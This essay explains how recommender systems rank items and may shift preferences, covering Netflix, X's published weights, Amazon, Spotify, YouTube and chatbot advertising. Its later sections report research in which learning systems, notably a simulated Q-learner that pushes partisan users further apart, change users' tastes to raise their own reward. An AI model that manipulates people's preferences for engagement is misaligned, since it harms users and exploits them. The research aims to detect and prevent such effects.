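# How recommender systems steer people's choices and change their preferences

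## What a recommender system does and what counts as changing a preference

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (films, products, posts) for a particular user. Online shops, streaming services and social media platforms depend on these systems because they offer far more items than anyone could look through. Netflix is a convenient example because it has described its own system several times. Its members see titles arranged in rows. According to an undated Netflix help page, the most recommended titles go at the top, and each row starts with its strongest recommendations on the left.

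The service builds the grid from a catalogue of everything it could show and a record of what the member played, for how long, at what time of day, on which device and how they rated it. The company says it doesn't use age or gender. Software combines the catalogue and the record to make a prediction for each title, then sorts the titles by those predictions. A new member can name a few favourite titles to start the process, but what they actually watch soon supersedes those answers, and recent viewing counts for more than older viewing.

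The order matters because people look at little of the page. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who worked at Netflix, reported in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that a typical member loses interest after perhaps 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. The home page then had about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each, or up to about 3,000 entries. They also estimated that the recommender influenced the choice behind about 80% of hours streamed, with search accounting for the rest. That figure records where viewing started, so it can't show what members would have watched under a different arrangement. Many would presumably have found the same popular series anyway.

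On its help page, Netflix refers both to titles a member will "enjoy" and to what a member is "most likely to watch". These predictions can differ, because people sometimes keep watching shows they don't think are good. The ranking objective is the quantity that the operator sets the system to maximise, such as predicted clicks, watch time or profit. Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Steering means raising the chance that a user picks an option the system favours, by any means of selection or presentation. Some steering works through placement alone, meaning where an item appears, without persuasive words. The favoured option may also be a sponsored item, which the system promotes because someone pays for it or the seller gains from it.

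### How the system predicts

A recommender system can match films to people using descriptions of the films. The radio service Pandora did this for music, with trained analysts who scored each song on hundreds of characteristics. Collaborative filtering needs no descriptions, only data on the behaviour of many users. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of Joe, who likes three films. The system looks for other users who liked the same three. All of them also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so the system recommends it to Joe first. Two of them liked *Dune*, so it comes next.

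Matrix factorisation is a more compact version of the same idea. Picture a table with a row for every user, a column for every film and a rating in the few cells where someone has given one. The method describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them, called factors. A film's numbers express how much of each factor it has, and a user's numbers express how much that person likes it. The predicted rating of film $i$ by user $u$ is

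$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^{T}p_u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i$ is the film's usual departure from that average, $b_u$ is the user's, and the last term multiplies the two lists of factors entry by entry and adds up the results. In the example that Koren and colleagues give, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more, and Joe is a critical viewer who gives 0.3 less, which makes 3.9 before any personal matching. Suppose now that *Titanic* scores 0.5 on some factor and Joe's liking for that factor is 0.8. The match adds 0.4 and the prediction becomes 4.3. Nobody has to name the factors. The software predicts ratings it already holds, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink it, over and over, with a penalty on large values so that it does not fit every quirk in the data. Then it fills in the empty cells.

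Star ratings mattered most to Netflix when it sent DVDs by post and had little other evidence that a member had watched anything. Streaming gave it a much richer record, including which recommendations a member saw but did not play, and the company moved away from ranking mainly by predicted star ratings. Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that users don't directly state their preferences in this kind of behavioural data. It also gives little evidence of what they dislike, since someone who never played a film might hate it or might not have noticed it.

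A system that predicts only the response to the next list is myopic. Long-horizon optimisation means choosing recommendations for their total effect over many future interactions. The usual tool is reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which software takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its rule for acting to increase its total reward over time. For a recommender, the action is a list of titles and the reward might be an hour of viewing. Such a system could favour the first episode of a long series over a film the member is more likely to play tonight, because the series brings the member back on many evenings.

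*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains how long-horizon methods create an incentive to change users' tastes. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because the catalogue holds more for them, or because people with strong tastes watch more than people with mild ones. Total engagement therefore rises if users acquire the tastes that are easier to serve, and a long-horizon method will reinforce any sequence of lists that brings this about, even if no engineer thought of it. Keeping a system myopic removes that incentive, though the paper notes that myopic systems can still move users in undesirable directions.

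Not every large platform runs a full reinforcement learner. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker built on a large language model. Its explicit objective is expected long-term member utility, which the paper calls a proxy for satisfaction and retention. The team pursues this objective with a simpler method than reinforcement learning. Separate models estimate which past engagements were associated with members returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue, and training gives those examples more weight. Reinforcement learning brought further gains in early experiments, but the team postponed it because of the training cost.

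Whatever the method, the system uses what members watch as training data for future recommendations, and what they watch is partly a result of earlier recommendations. This cycle is called a feedback loop.

### Choice, valuation and taste

Suppose Netflix moves a Danish crime drama to the top left of the screen for someone who mostly watches comedies, and they play it. The placement has changed the viewer's choice, which is what they pick now. It may also have changed their valuation, which is how much they think the drama is worth, as shown by what they say or pay. Taste is what they go on liking later, so if their taste had changed, they would still be looking for Danish dramas a year later, perhaps on a rival service. A preference shift is a change in valuation or taste, rather than in a single choice.

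A new choice need not mean a new preference. The simplest explanation is that the viewer may not have known the drama existed. The viewer may also have learned something true about it. Netflix's software selects which facts to display beside a title, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt mention an Oscar as one of them. A person who has always liked prizewinning films and now picks this one is acting on an old taste with better information. Carroll and colleagues write a user's preferences as a list of numbers $u$, an item as a list $x$, and the item's value to the user as the product $u^{T}x$. In this notation, a preference changes only when $u$ changes. Showing different items or correcting a mistaken belief about $x$ can alter the choice without changing $u$.

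A recommender system can therefore have a large effect on what people choose without changing their tastes. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt computed an "effective catalogue size", which is close to 1 if nearly all viewing goes to a single video and close to the full number of titles if viewing is spread evenly. At the typical depth in the ranking from which members picked, it was about four times as large under personalised ranking as under ranking by popularity. Members might have acquired more varied tastes, but a simpler explanation is that their tastes were already varied and ranking by popularity had kept this from showing in what they watched.

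Choice is the easiest to measure, because researchers can show different lists to people at random and count what they pick. Companies do this very precisely. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, Li and colleagues could detect a gain of 0.006% in the company's core online metric. Measuring valuation requires a rating or a price, ideally with real money at stake. Ideally, everyone has also tried the item first, so that a difference between the groups does not merely reflect who knew more. Taste is the hardest to measure, because the researcher has to come back after the steering has stopped and offer both groups the same neutral set of options.

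Usage records alone seldom meet that standard. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a system that keeps learning gets better at predicting its users, it may have learned about them, they may have changed, or it may have taught them to behave in ways that score well. Ratings are ambiguous too. Koren and colleagues let their model of a user vary over time, since a fan of psychological thrillers may become a fan of crime dramas within a year. But they also list reasons other than a change in taste why someone who used to give an average film four stars might now give it three, such as a gradual shift in how they use the scale or a different member of the household giving the rating.

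People's tastes also change without a recommender, so a before-and-after comparison proves little. Carroll and colleagues propose comparing preferences with how they would have evolved under a recommender that picks at random, which approximates having none. The researchers concede that their method will flag some harmless changes as suspect. Their baseline is also debatable because users still see a list of recommendations, but some comparison of this kind is unavoidable. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable preference influence occurs in practice.

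### Preferences that people construct when asked

A long line of work in psychology and economics suggests that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever is available at the time. This casts doubt on the assumption we have made so far, that the viewer already has a definite preference for the system to find or alter.

In the classic demonstration, published in 2003 as *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device chose which of the two answers would decide a real purchase, so careless answers could cost money. Students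 with numbers above the median stated values 57% to 107% higher than the rest. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. The pull of a number seen beforehand on a later judgement is called anchoring.

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The level of their valuations was arbitrary but the order was sensible, hence the title. Another experiment separated level from order more sharply. Ninety students heard an unpleasant noise and, after considering an amount made from the first three digits of their social security number, named the payment they would need to hear it again. Those with high numbers demanded $5.76 on average, against $3.55 for those with low ones. But when they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled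 milk, the anchor made no detectable difference. On this evidence, a recommender can raise what people will pay without making them like anything more. Consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid, also becomes harder to interpret, since an anchor that inflates willingness to pay inflates the surplus while the product stays the same.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the manipulation and found very weak anchoring with common market goods and none with lotteries. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, gathered 53 studies of stated buying and selling prices because later results were weaker and less consistent than early ones. The largest survey, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes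 across all kinds of judgement. The average gap between high and low anchors was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, but effects were reduced or absent when the anchor was a random number or when participants had incentives. The social security experiment had both features, so its threefold price differences are a poor guide to the usual effect of anchors. A predicted star rating is a different kind of anchor, because it looks like information about the film. Its effect on the rating a user gives after trying the item is called preference pollution.

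The broader idea rests on more than one experiment. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely and colleagues, presents three further studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. Such a person has no settled preference to shift, and whoever first presents the option helps form one.

### Informing, nudging, persuading and manipulating

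A film service has to show its films in some order, so it cannot avoid influencing what people watch. Behavioural scientists use the term "choice architecture" for the setting in which people choose, including the layout of the options. One part of it is the default, the option that takes effect unless the person acts, such as a next episode that starts by itself.

Informing people means giving them true, relevant facts and letting them weigh those facts themselves. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose so that they are more likely to pick one option, without removing the others or making them much harder or more expensive to choose. Persuasion uses words or pictures to argue or appeal for an option. These categories can overlap, and a banner reading "Oscar winner" informs, nudges and persuades at once.

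Scholars disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) collects several tests for unacceptable influence. For the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, an influence is manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Colburn objects to hidden processes, which leave people with preferences whose origin they cannot understand. The economist Richard Thaler asks whose interest the design serves, and calls it "sludge" when it works against the person it acts on. Suppose a service puts its most profitable film in the best position without labelling it, and the viewer enjoys the film. Colburn's test counts against the service. Thaler's gives a less clear result, because the viewer lost nothing obvious. The result of Sunstein's depends on whether position on a screen bypasses reflection or only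 gives it a starting point. Showing that a design steers people, even strongly, is therefore not enough to establish whether it manipulates them.

Several of these tests rely on reflective preferences, which are what people say they want after thinking about it and may differ from what they click. Franklin and colleagues also consider preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy gossip programmes and wish they did not. They warn against assuming that a calm, well-informed answer is always the true one, because some people feel that their real preferences come out in emotional moments. A judgement-supporting design is meant to avoid settling this question. It helps users compare options and decide, for instance by setting out how three films differ, without pushing them towards one.

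## How commercial recommenders promote an option: code, company papers and court records

Few companies publish their ranking objectives. The main exception is X (formerly Twitter), which released part of its ranking code in March 2023 and much fuller versions in 2026. Its default feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers. Amazon, Spotify and YouTube have disclosed less, so outsiders rely on engineers' papers, independent measurements, press reports and lawsuits.

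### From a few thousand posts to 35

The first step is to gather candidates. According to X's (2026) guide to its code, a program called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another called Phoenix searches posts from all other accounts. Much as in matrix factorisation, Phoenix represents the user and each post as a list of numbers, and it retrieves the posts whose lists give the largest product with the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

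Next, a neural network adapted from Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, predicts how the user would respond to each remaining post. It estimates separate probabilities for many actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The network processes each post with the user's history but without the other candidates, so they don't affect its score.

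X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules from the system. That fairly describes the predictions, but people at X still decide how much each predicted action counts and adjust the results afterwards.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, reports that when a user requests a fresh feed, the system gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. It keeps the other 15 as spares because some safety checks run after the ranking and may remove posts.

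### How the weights turn predictions into a ranking

The basic score of a post is a weighted sum,

$$S = \sum_i w_i P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the predicted probability that this user takes action $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight X gives that action. The weights are the nearest thing to a written statement of what the company wants from its users.

In 2023, Twitter's recommendation algorithm gave replies much more weight than likes or reposts. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, in a set that had already replaced the first one Twitter published. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, according to Social Media Today.

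X published working weights again on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, for the Russian site SecurityLab, that the weights for likes and reposts were unchanged, while the weight for a reply had fallen to 5, the same as for a quotation. Copying a post's link had the highest positive weight among the ordinary actions, 20. Users who copy a link are usually about to send it to someone outside X. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives newer values from about the start of December. Mick is an X user who goes through each release with an AI model's help, so those figures are less certain than a company statement.

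| Predicted action | August 2026 (Antipov) | December 2026 (Mick) |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

In the code X released in August, each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will act. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. X added a note saying this the day after the release, because many people had divided the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and is a thousand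 times less likely to report it, the like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the report subtracts about 0.012, less than half as much.

An example with invented probabilities shows how the weights steer a feed. Suppose a user follows a friend who posts a holiday photo. The user has a 10% chance of liking it, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.1% chance of marking it "not interested". With the August weights, the score is

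$$0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 - 0.043 = 0.077$$

Now take a stranger's post that starts an argument. The chance of a like is only 4%, but the chance of a reply is also 4%, and the chances of a copied link and of "not interested" are 0.2% each. The sum is

$$0.02 + 0.20 + 0.04 - 0.086 = 0.174$$

X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which lowers the argument's score to 0.130. It still ranks above the photo, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it. But if the predicted chance that the user will click "not interested" rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, the argument's score drops to about 0.065 and the photo ranks higher. So viewers who use that button may have real influence over their feed, provided the model learns from their clicks.

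Time spent is a more awkward signal. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, welcomed the apparent absence in 2023 of any prediction about whether a user would pause on a post. People slow down to look at things they would never choose to share, and a system that rewards pausing will find more of them. (The 2023 formula did include 10 points for opening a conversation and staying at least two minutes.)

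X has since moved towards measuring attention. The August code gives a post 0.004 points for each second of predicted viewing, so 125 seconds adds as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). Mick also found that the latest code includes a score for finishing a video, though its weight was zero. Reading a long post to the end may well be better evidence that someone valued it than a quick like, but it could equally mean that the post infuriated them.

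### Adjustments after the sum

X then adjusts the scores by rules that have little to do with how much the user would like each post. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's first post in the feed keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps about 44%, and no later post keeps less than 25%. The 0.75 multiplier for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow also applies to replies and reposts by accounts the user does follow, so only the followed accounts' original posts are exempt. Another step spreads similar posts apart. For authors with fewer than 1,000 followers, the August code could lift a post that few people had seen to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place, which lets X test whether users want it.

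One rule raises the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 when the user and the author follow each other and the post is an original. This mostly promotes posts by friends the user is likely to answer, and does little for friends whose posts the user reads without replying. X presumably wants these conversations because they keep both people on the service.

Operators also have to deal with people who write posts to score well in the ranking formula. X has begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, quoted by Mick, predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post". Mick could not confirm that this exclusion was active, because the last switch controlling it isn't in the public code. The need for such labels is a sign that a weighted sum can be a poor measure of what users enjoy, since a post can earn replies by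 asking for them.

After the ranking code produces an ordered list of posts, a separate program inserts the advertisements. By default, this program separates the ordinary posts that are safe to put beside an advertisement from those that aren't, then builds groups around the safe ones. It can therefore move an ordinary post above or below its ranked position for the advertiser's benefit. Suggestions of accounts to follow go into the sixth slot.

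### Gaps in the published code

In January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that decides which "organic and advertising posts" X recommends, and to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The August release came closest to keeping that promise. In Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves. But *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the release, lists omissions including the live Phoenix model's trained weights, some of the safety thresholds and the auction that chooses advertisements. Without the auction, outsiders can't work out how much relevance X gives up to show a better-paying advertisement.

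Outsiders also can't check that X's servers run exactly the code it publishes. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the 2023 release heavily redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic.

Even complete and accurate code isn't enough to work out the effect on users. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan explains that this doesn't mean their audience grew by the same factor. A higher score moves a post up some people's feeds, and whether those people respond affects where it appears next. The audience could therefore have grown by a factor of less than two or more than four, and only Twitter could have measured the change.

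*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) puts the 2023 weights for replies, reposts and likes into a simulation. The published list had no weight for quotations, so the researchers chose 2. Simulations like this can show what a scoring rule tends to promote in an artificial population, but measuring how X's feed affects real people requires experiments with them.

### Adding profit to the score

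X's weights reward engagement, which the company turns into money by selling advertisements. A shop or a film service can put money into the score directly. Suppose film A has a 0.60 predicted chance of being watched and earns the service a margin of $1, while film B has a 0.50 chance and earns $2. Let the score be

$$\text{score} = \text{chance} + k \times \text{margin}$$

where $k$ says how much the operator cares about margin. At $k = 0$, A leads by 0.60 to 0.50. At $k = 0.2$, B leads by 0.90 to 0.80. The order flips at $k = 0.1$, where the operator is willing to give up ten percentage points of watching for one more dollar of margin. The user sees two films in a row on a screen either way, and nothing on that screen reveals $k$.

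Adding the margin is crude because it rewards a high-margin item that hardly anyone wants. A film with a 0.05 chance of a sale and a $5 margin would score 1.05 at $k = 0.2$ and beat both A and B. A firm seeking profit would do better to multiply the chance by the margin, which gives the expected profit. B still ranks first by this method, with $1.00 against $0.60 for A and $0.25 for the high-margin film. Because the formula still includes the chance of a sale, a profit-seeking recommender has to keep predicting tastes well, and its lists can look reasonable to users.

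In the best-known dispute over whether a large company does this, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2019 that Amazon had changed its product search to favour items that earned it more profit. According to the newspaper, Amazon's lawyers had objected to using profit directly, so engineers added other measures that correlated with profit. Amazon denied that it had changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. The newspaper's sources were people who had worked on the project, and Amazon has not published the formula.

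Researchers can compare the positions of similar products without seeing the ranking formula. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay did this in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), using a browser extension that recorded what a panel of volunteers saw when they searched. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than products with similar observable characteristics, and their advantage was 30% to 60% as large as that of sponsored products. This is good evidence that the placement favoured Amazon, but weaker evidence that Amazon intended it to, because the company may hold information that the researchers lacked, such as how often buyers return each product.

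The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, makes the stronger allegation. In September 2023, the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Their complaint alleges that Amazon filled its search results with paid advertisements, including ones it knew were irrelevant, and favoured its own products over others it knew were better. If that is right, Amazon's managers knew it was promoting products other than the ones shoppers would have preferred.

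Amazon replied that the challenged practices had produced more choice, lower prices and faster delivery. The judge let most of the case go ahead in 2024, and the court later scheduled the trial for February 2027. The $2.5 billion settlement Amazon reached with the FTC in September 2025 resolved a separate case about how it enrolled customers in Prime.

### Spotify's Discovery Mode

Spotify has been more open about exchanging placement for money. Under Discovery Mode, which it announced in November 2020, an artist or label picks songs to promote and pays nothing in advance. Spotify's software is then more likely to choose those songs in certain personalised settings, such as radio and the music that starts when an album ends. In return, Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from their streams in those settings.

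This is close to the film example with $k$ above zero, because a promoted song costs Spotify less to play than an equally suitable song at the full rate. Spotify responds that it guarantees no placements, recommends only music it thinks listeners will want, and quickly withdraws songs that do badly. This is plausible, because a radio feature that played unwelcome songs would lose listeners. But a song that is slightly worse for the listener could still replace one that is slightly better, and the listener would have no way to notice.

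Critics object to the scheme's effects on both artists and listeners. In 2021, members of the US House Judiciary Committee wrote to Spotify that they worried all artists would feel forced to accept the lower rate, and that none would then gain prominence from it. In November 2025, a subscriber sued Spotify in New York, comparing the scheme to payola, the old practice of paying radio stations to play records without telling the audience. Spotify called the subscriber's claims nonsense.

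### YouTube and long-horizon optimisation

YouTube's engineers have published more than most about what their system maximises. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), Covington, Adams and Sargin explained that they ranked videos by expected watch time because ranking by clicks promoted misleading videos that people soon stopped watching. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhao and colleagues, describes a later ranker that resembles X's. It predicts several kinds of engagement and satisfaction for each video and combines these predictions using weights that people tune by hand.

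Both of these rankers score the next video. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019, describes a reinforcement learner that YouTube used in production to choose among millions of videos. It was rewarded for what the user watched afterwards as well as for the recommended video. It learned from records produced by earlier recommenders, in which a video could collect many views simply because the old system showed it constantly. To correct for this, the team gave less weight to choices the old system had made often and more to those it had made rarely. The paper's "long-term" reward covered roughly four to ten hours, which is long enough for an evening's viewing but much too short to directly reward a slow change in someone's tastes.

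A second method, *SlateQ* (Ie and colleagues, 2019), avoids estimating a long-term value for every possible list of videos, because there are far too many lists. It assumes that the user picks at most one video from a list and that only the chosen video affects what happens next. The value of a list is then the average of its videos' long-term values, weighted by the chance that the user picks each one, so the software only has to learn values for single videos. In a live test on YouTube, the method increased engagement compared with a ranker that considered only immediate engagement.

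Carroll and colleagues worried that long-horizon methods create an incentive to change users. The closest thing to a company statement on this comes from a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen, the lead author of that year's paper. According to the *New York Times*, Chen said the new system could lead users toward a different state, whereas earlier systems recommended familiar content. Chen also said it had raised views across the site by nearly 1%. YouTube confirmed that it used the system but said its purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias towards popular videos.

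Those accounts are compatible. A system that stops favouring popular videos will show people unfamiliar ones, and some people will go on to watch more videos like them. The engineers measured that extra watching but did not test whether anyone's tastes had changed.

### Presentation

People click more on whatever is at the top, so a ranker trained on raw clicks will overrate the items it already put there. Zhao and colleagues added a small network to YouTube's ranker to estimate how much of each click was due to position. The system leaves out that estimate when it ranks new videos.

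A recommender can also personalize the image it shows for a title. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (2017) describes software that does this by trying different images on different members and learning which ones lead to viewing. Someone who watches many romances might see the couple from *Good Will Hunting*, while someone who watches comedies might see Robin Williams. Both images show actors who are in the film, but a comedy fan could reasonably expect more jokes than it contains. Netflix's engineers wrote that they wanted to avoid misleading images.

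Other parts of the presentation also promote the recommended option. A reason such as "because you watched" a certain film both informs and persuades the user, and autoplay makes the system's next choice the default. A "sponsored" label, unusually, gives the user a reason to discount the recommendation.

### Advertising in chatbots

A chatbot usually recommends one product or a few, so a sponsored product has fewer competitors on the screen than in a shop's search results. The chatbot writes its recommendations in sentences and can adapt them to everything the user has just told it. Microsoft began placing advertisements in the chat version of its Bing search engine in 2023. The AI search company Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024. Perplexity's software, not the advertiser, wrote the answers.

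OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, starting with adults in the United States on the free version or the cheapest subscription. The company said that it would label the advertisements and place them below the answer, that they would not influence the answer, and that it would not sell users' conversations to advertisers. The following month, its competitor Anthropic said it would keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertisements.

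In the terms of the film example, OpenAI promised to keep $k$ at zero in the answer and confine advertising to a labelled box underneath. Users cannot check this directly. An outsider could test part of it by asking the same questions with and without advertisements and comparing the answers. But if the company had trained the model to favour advertisers, the comparison would miss that bias because it would affect both sets of answers.

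## Mathematical models of how recommendations shift preferences

Suppose a news app shows a user one story per round. The user engages with dry news with a chance of 0.5, however often the app shows it. Sensational news starts at 0.4, but each showing raises the chance by 0.1, up to a ceiling of 0.9. Over ten rounds, dry news brings in an expected 5.0 engagements. Sensational news brings in

$$0.4+0.5+0.6+0.7+0.8+(5\times 0.9)=7.5$$

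The total for sensational news is behind for the first two rounds, level after three and ahead from the fourth. A system that plans at least four rounds ahead will therefore show sensational news, and the gain comes entirely from changing the user's interest. If that interest had stayed at 0.4, ten sensational stories would have brought in only 4.0.

A myopic system compares 0.4 with 0.5 and shows dry news. But recommenders usually try out some items to learn how people respond. If this one tries two sensational stories, the chance rises to 0.6, and from then on the system shows nothing else. The user ends up with the same taste, even though the system does no planning.

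The example assumes that exposure raises interest, that the rise lasts and that the user never gets bored. Researchers' models are more elaborate, but each relies on assumptions like these. The models show what would happen if people responded as assumed, but they don't test whether people do.

### Taste as part of the state

The standard form for planning problems like this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a state, the available actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward. In the news example the state has to include the user's taste, which depends on $n$, the number of sensational stories the user has seen, counted up to five. With $T$ rounds left, the best total the system can expect is

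$$V_T(n)=\max\{\,0.5+V_{T-1}(n),\;\; 0.4+0.1n+V_{T-1}(\min(n+1,5))\,\}$$

The first option is to show dry news, which leaves the user unchanged. The second is to show sensational news, which makes the user like it a little more. After the first of the ten rounds, a user who has seen one sensational story yields 7.1 engagements over the remaining nine, compared with 6.6 for a user who has seen none. So the system gives up 0.1 engagements in the first round to gain 0.5 later. This incentive disappears in the last round because no rounds remain in which to benefit. A myopic system never has the incentive because it treats every round as the last.

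Long-horizon systems often discount the future, multiplying each round's reward by a factor below 1 for every round of delay. If the example went on forever, always showing sensational news would beat always showing dry news whenever the factor was above about 0.51, so even a system that discounts fairly heavily would choose it. The length of a round in real time matters more, because over a horizon of several hours, like that of YouTube's reinforcement learner, a slow change in taste would bring almost no reward.

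### How a myopic system can act on a long-term incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It could change who uses the service, for example by showing inflammatory stories that drive moderate readers away, or it could change what the remaining readers like. Only a change in what readers like is a preference shift, but either change would raise the accuracy that the company measures.

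In their terms, myopic training hides the incentive to change users. Changing users would still improve the score, but the software doesn't learn to do it. Their main finding is that a seemingly harmless change to the training can lead the software to learn this.

They showed this with a small game in which software plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so constant defection averages minus half a point per round and constant cooperation averages zero. Software that maximises only its current-round reward should defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. They then added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and the training process periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each copy still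 trained only on its immediate reward, but the replacement process favoured copies that did well over time. With large populations, the software often learned to cooperate.

Companies do something similar when they test several rankers for a few weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. In the news example, a myopic ranker that happened to show two sensational stories at the start would score 7.5 over ten rounds, while one that didn't would score 5.0. The company would keep the first ranker and might never learn why it scored higher.

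Even without selection, setting the weight on future rewards to zero did not guarantee myopic behavior. With that setting, Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action in each state, kept cooperating in three of five runs. The software tended to repeat its moves, so its estimate of the value of cooperating came mostly from cases where it had also cooperated on the previous move, and that estimate was too high.

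Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a topic always increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and below that level population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. As a remedy, the researchers tried moving the recommenders between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused in its users. This worked in the small games but not in the news simulation. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulated users, the simulation is evidence about how training methods affect drift, not about how real readers behave.

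### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines recommenders designed to plan ahead. It defines user tampering as changing a user's opinions in order to get more reward from that user later. In the paper's causal diagram, a recommendation affects clicks directly and may also affect opinions, which affect later clicks. If influencing opinions increases the system's reward, the system could learn to tamper.

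Their test for whether a particular system does learn tampering is to compare its recommendations with those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the system exploits tampering. The definition is precise, but nobody can build the comparison world outside a simulation.

A recommender system can learn to shift users' preferences without having a concept of opinion. It needs only a record of clicks and enough experience to learn that some sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks. It also doesn't corrupt its own scoring, since a click still counts as one click. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies designed for software that interferes with its own reward therefore don't carry over. One that might is to score recommendations against a frozen model of the user's tastes. But a user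 who independently became interested in politics would then keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

Their simulation had three news sources (left, centre and right) and five users, each of whom received 30 recommendations. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever a partisan user saw an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking articles from their own side went up, to a maximum of 75%. The researchers trained a Q-learning system to get as many clicks as possible.

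With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whom the simulation didn't allow to become polarised, got articles matching their initial tastes. This difference is good evidence that the system was responding to its ability to influence the partisans and wasn't just exploring. It also used the strategy on partisans who weren't part of its training.

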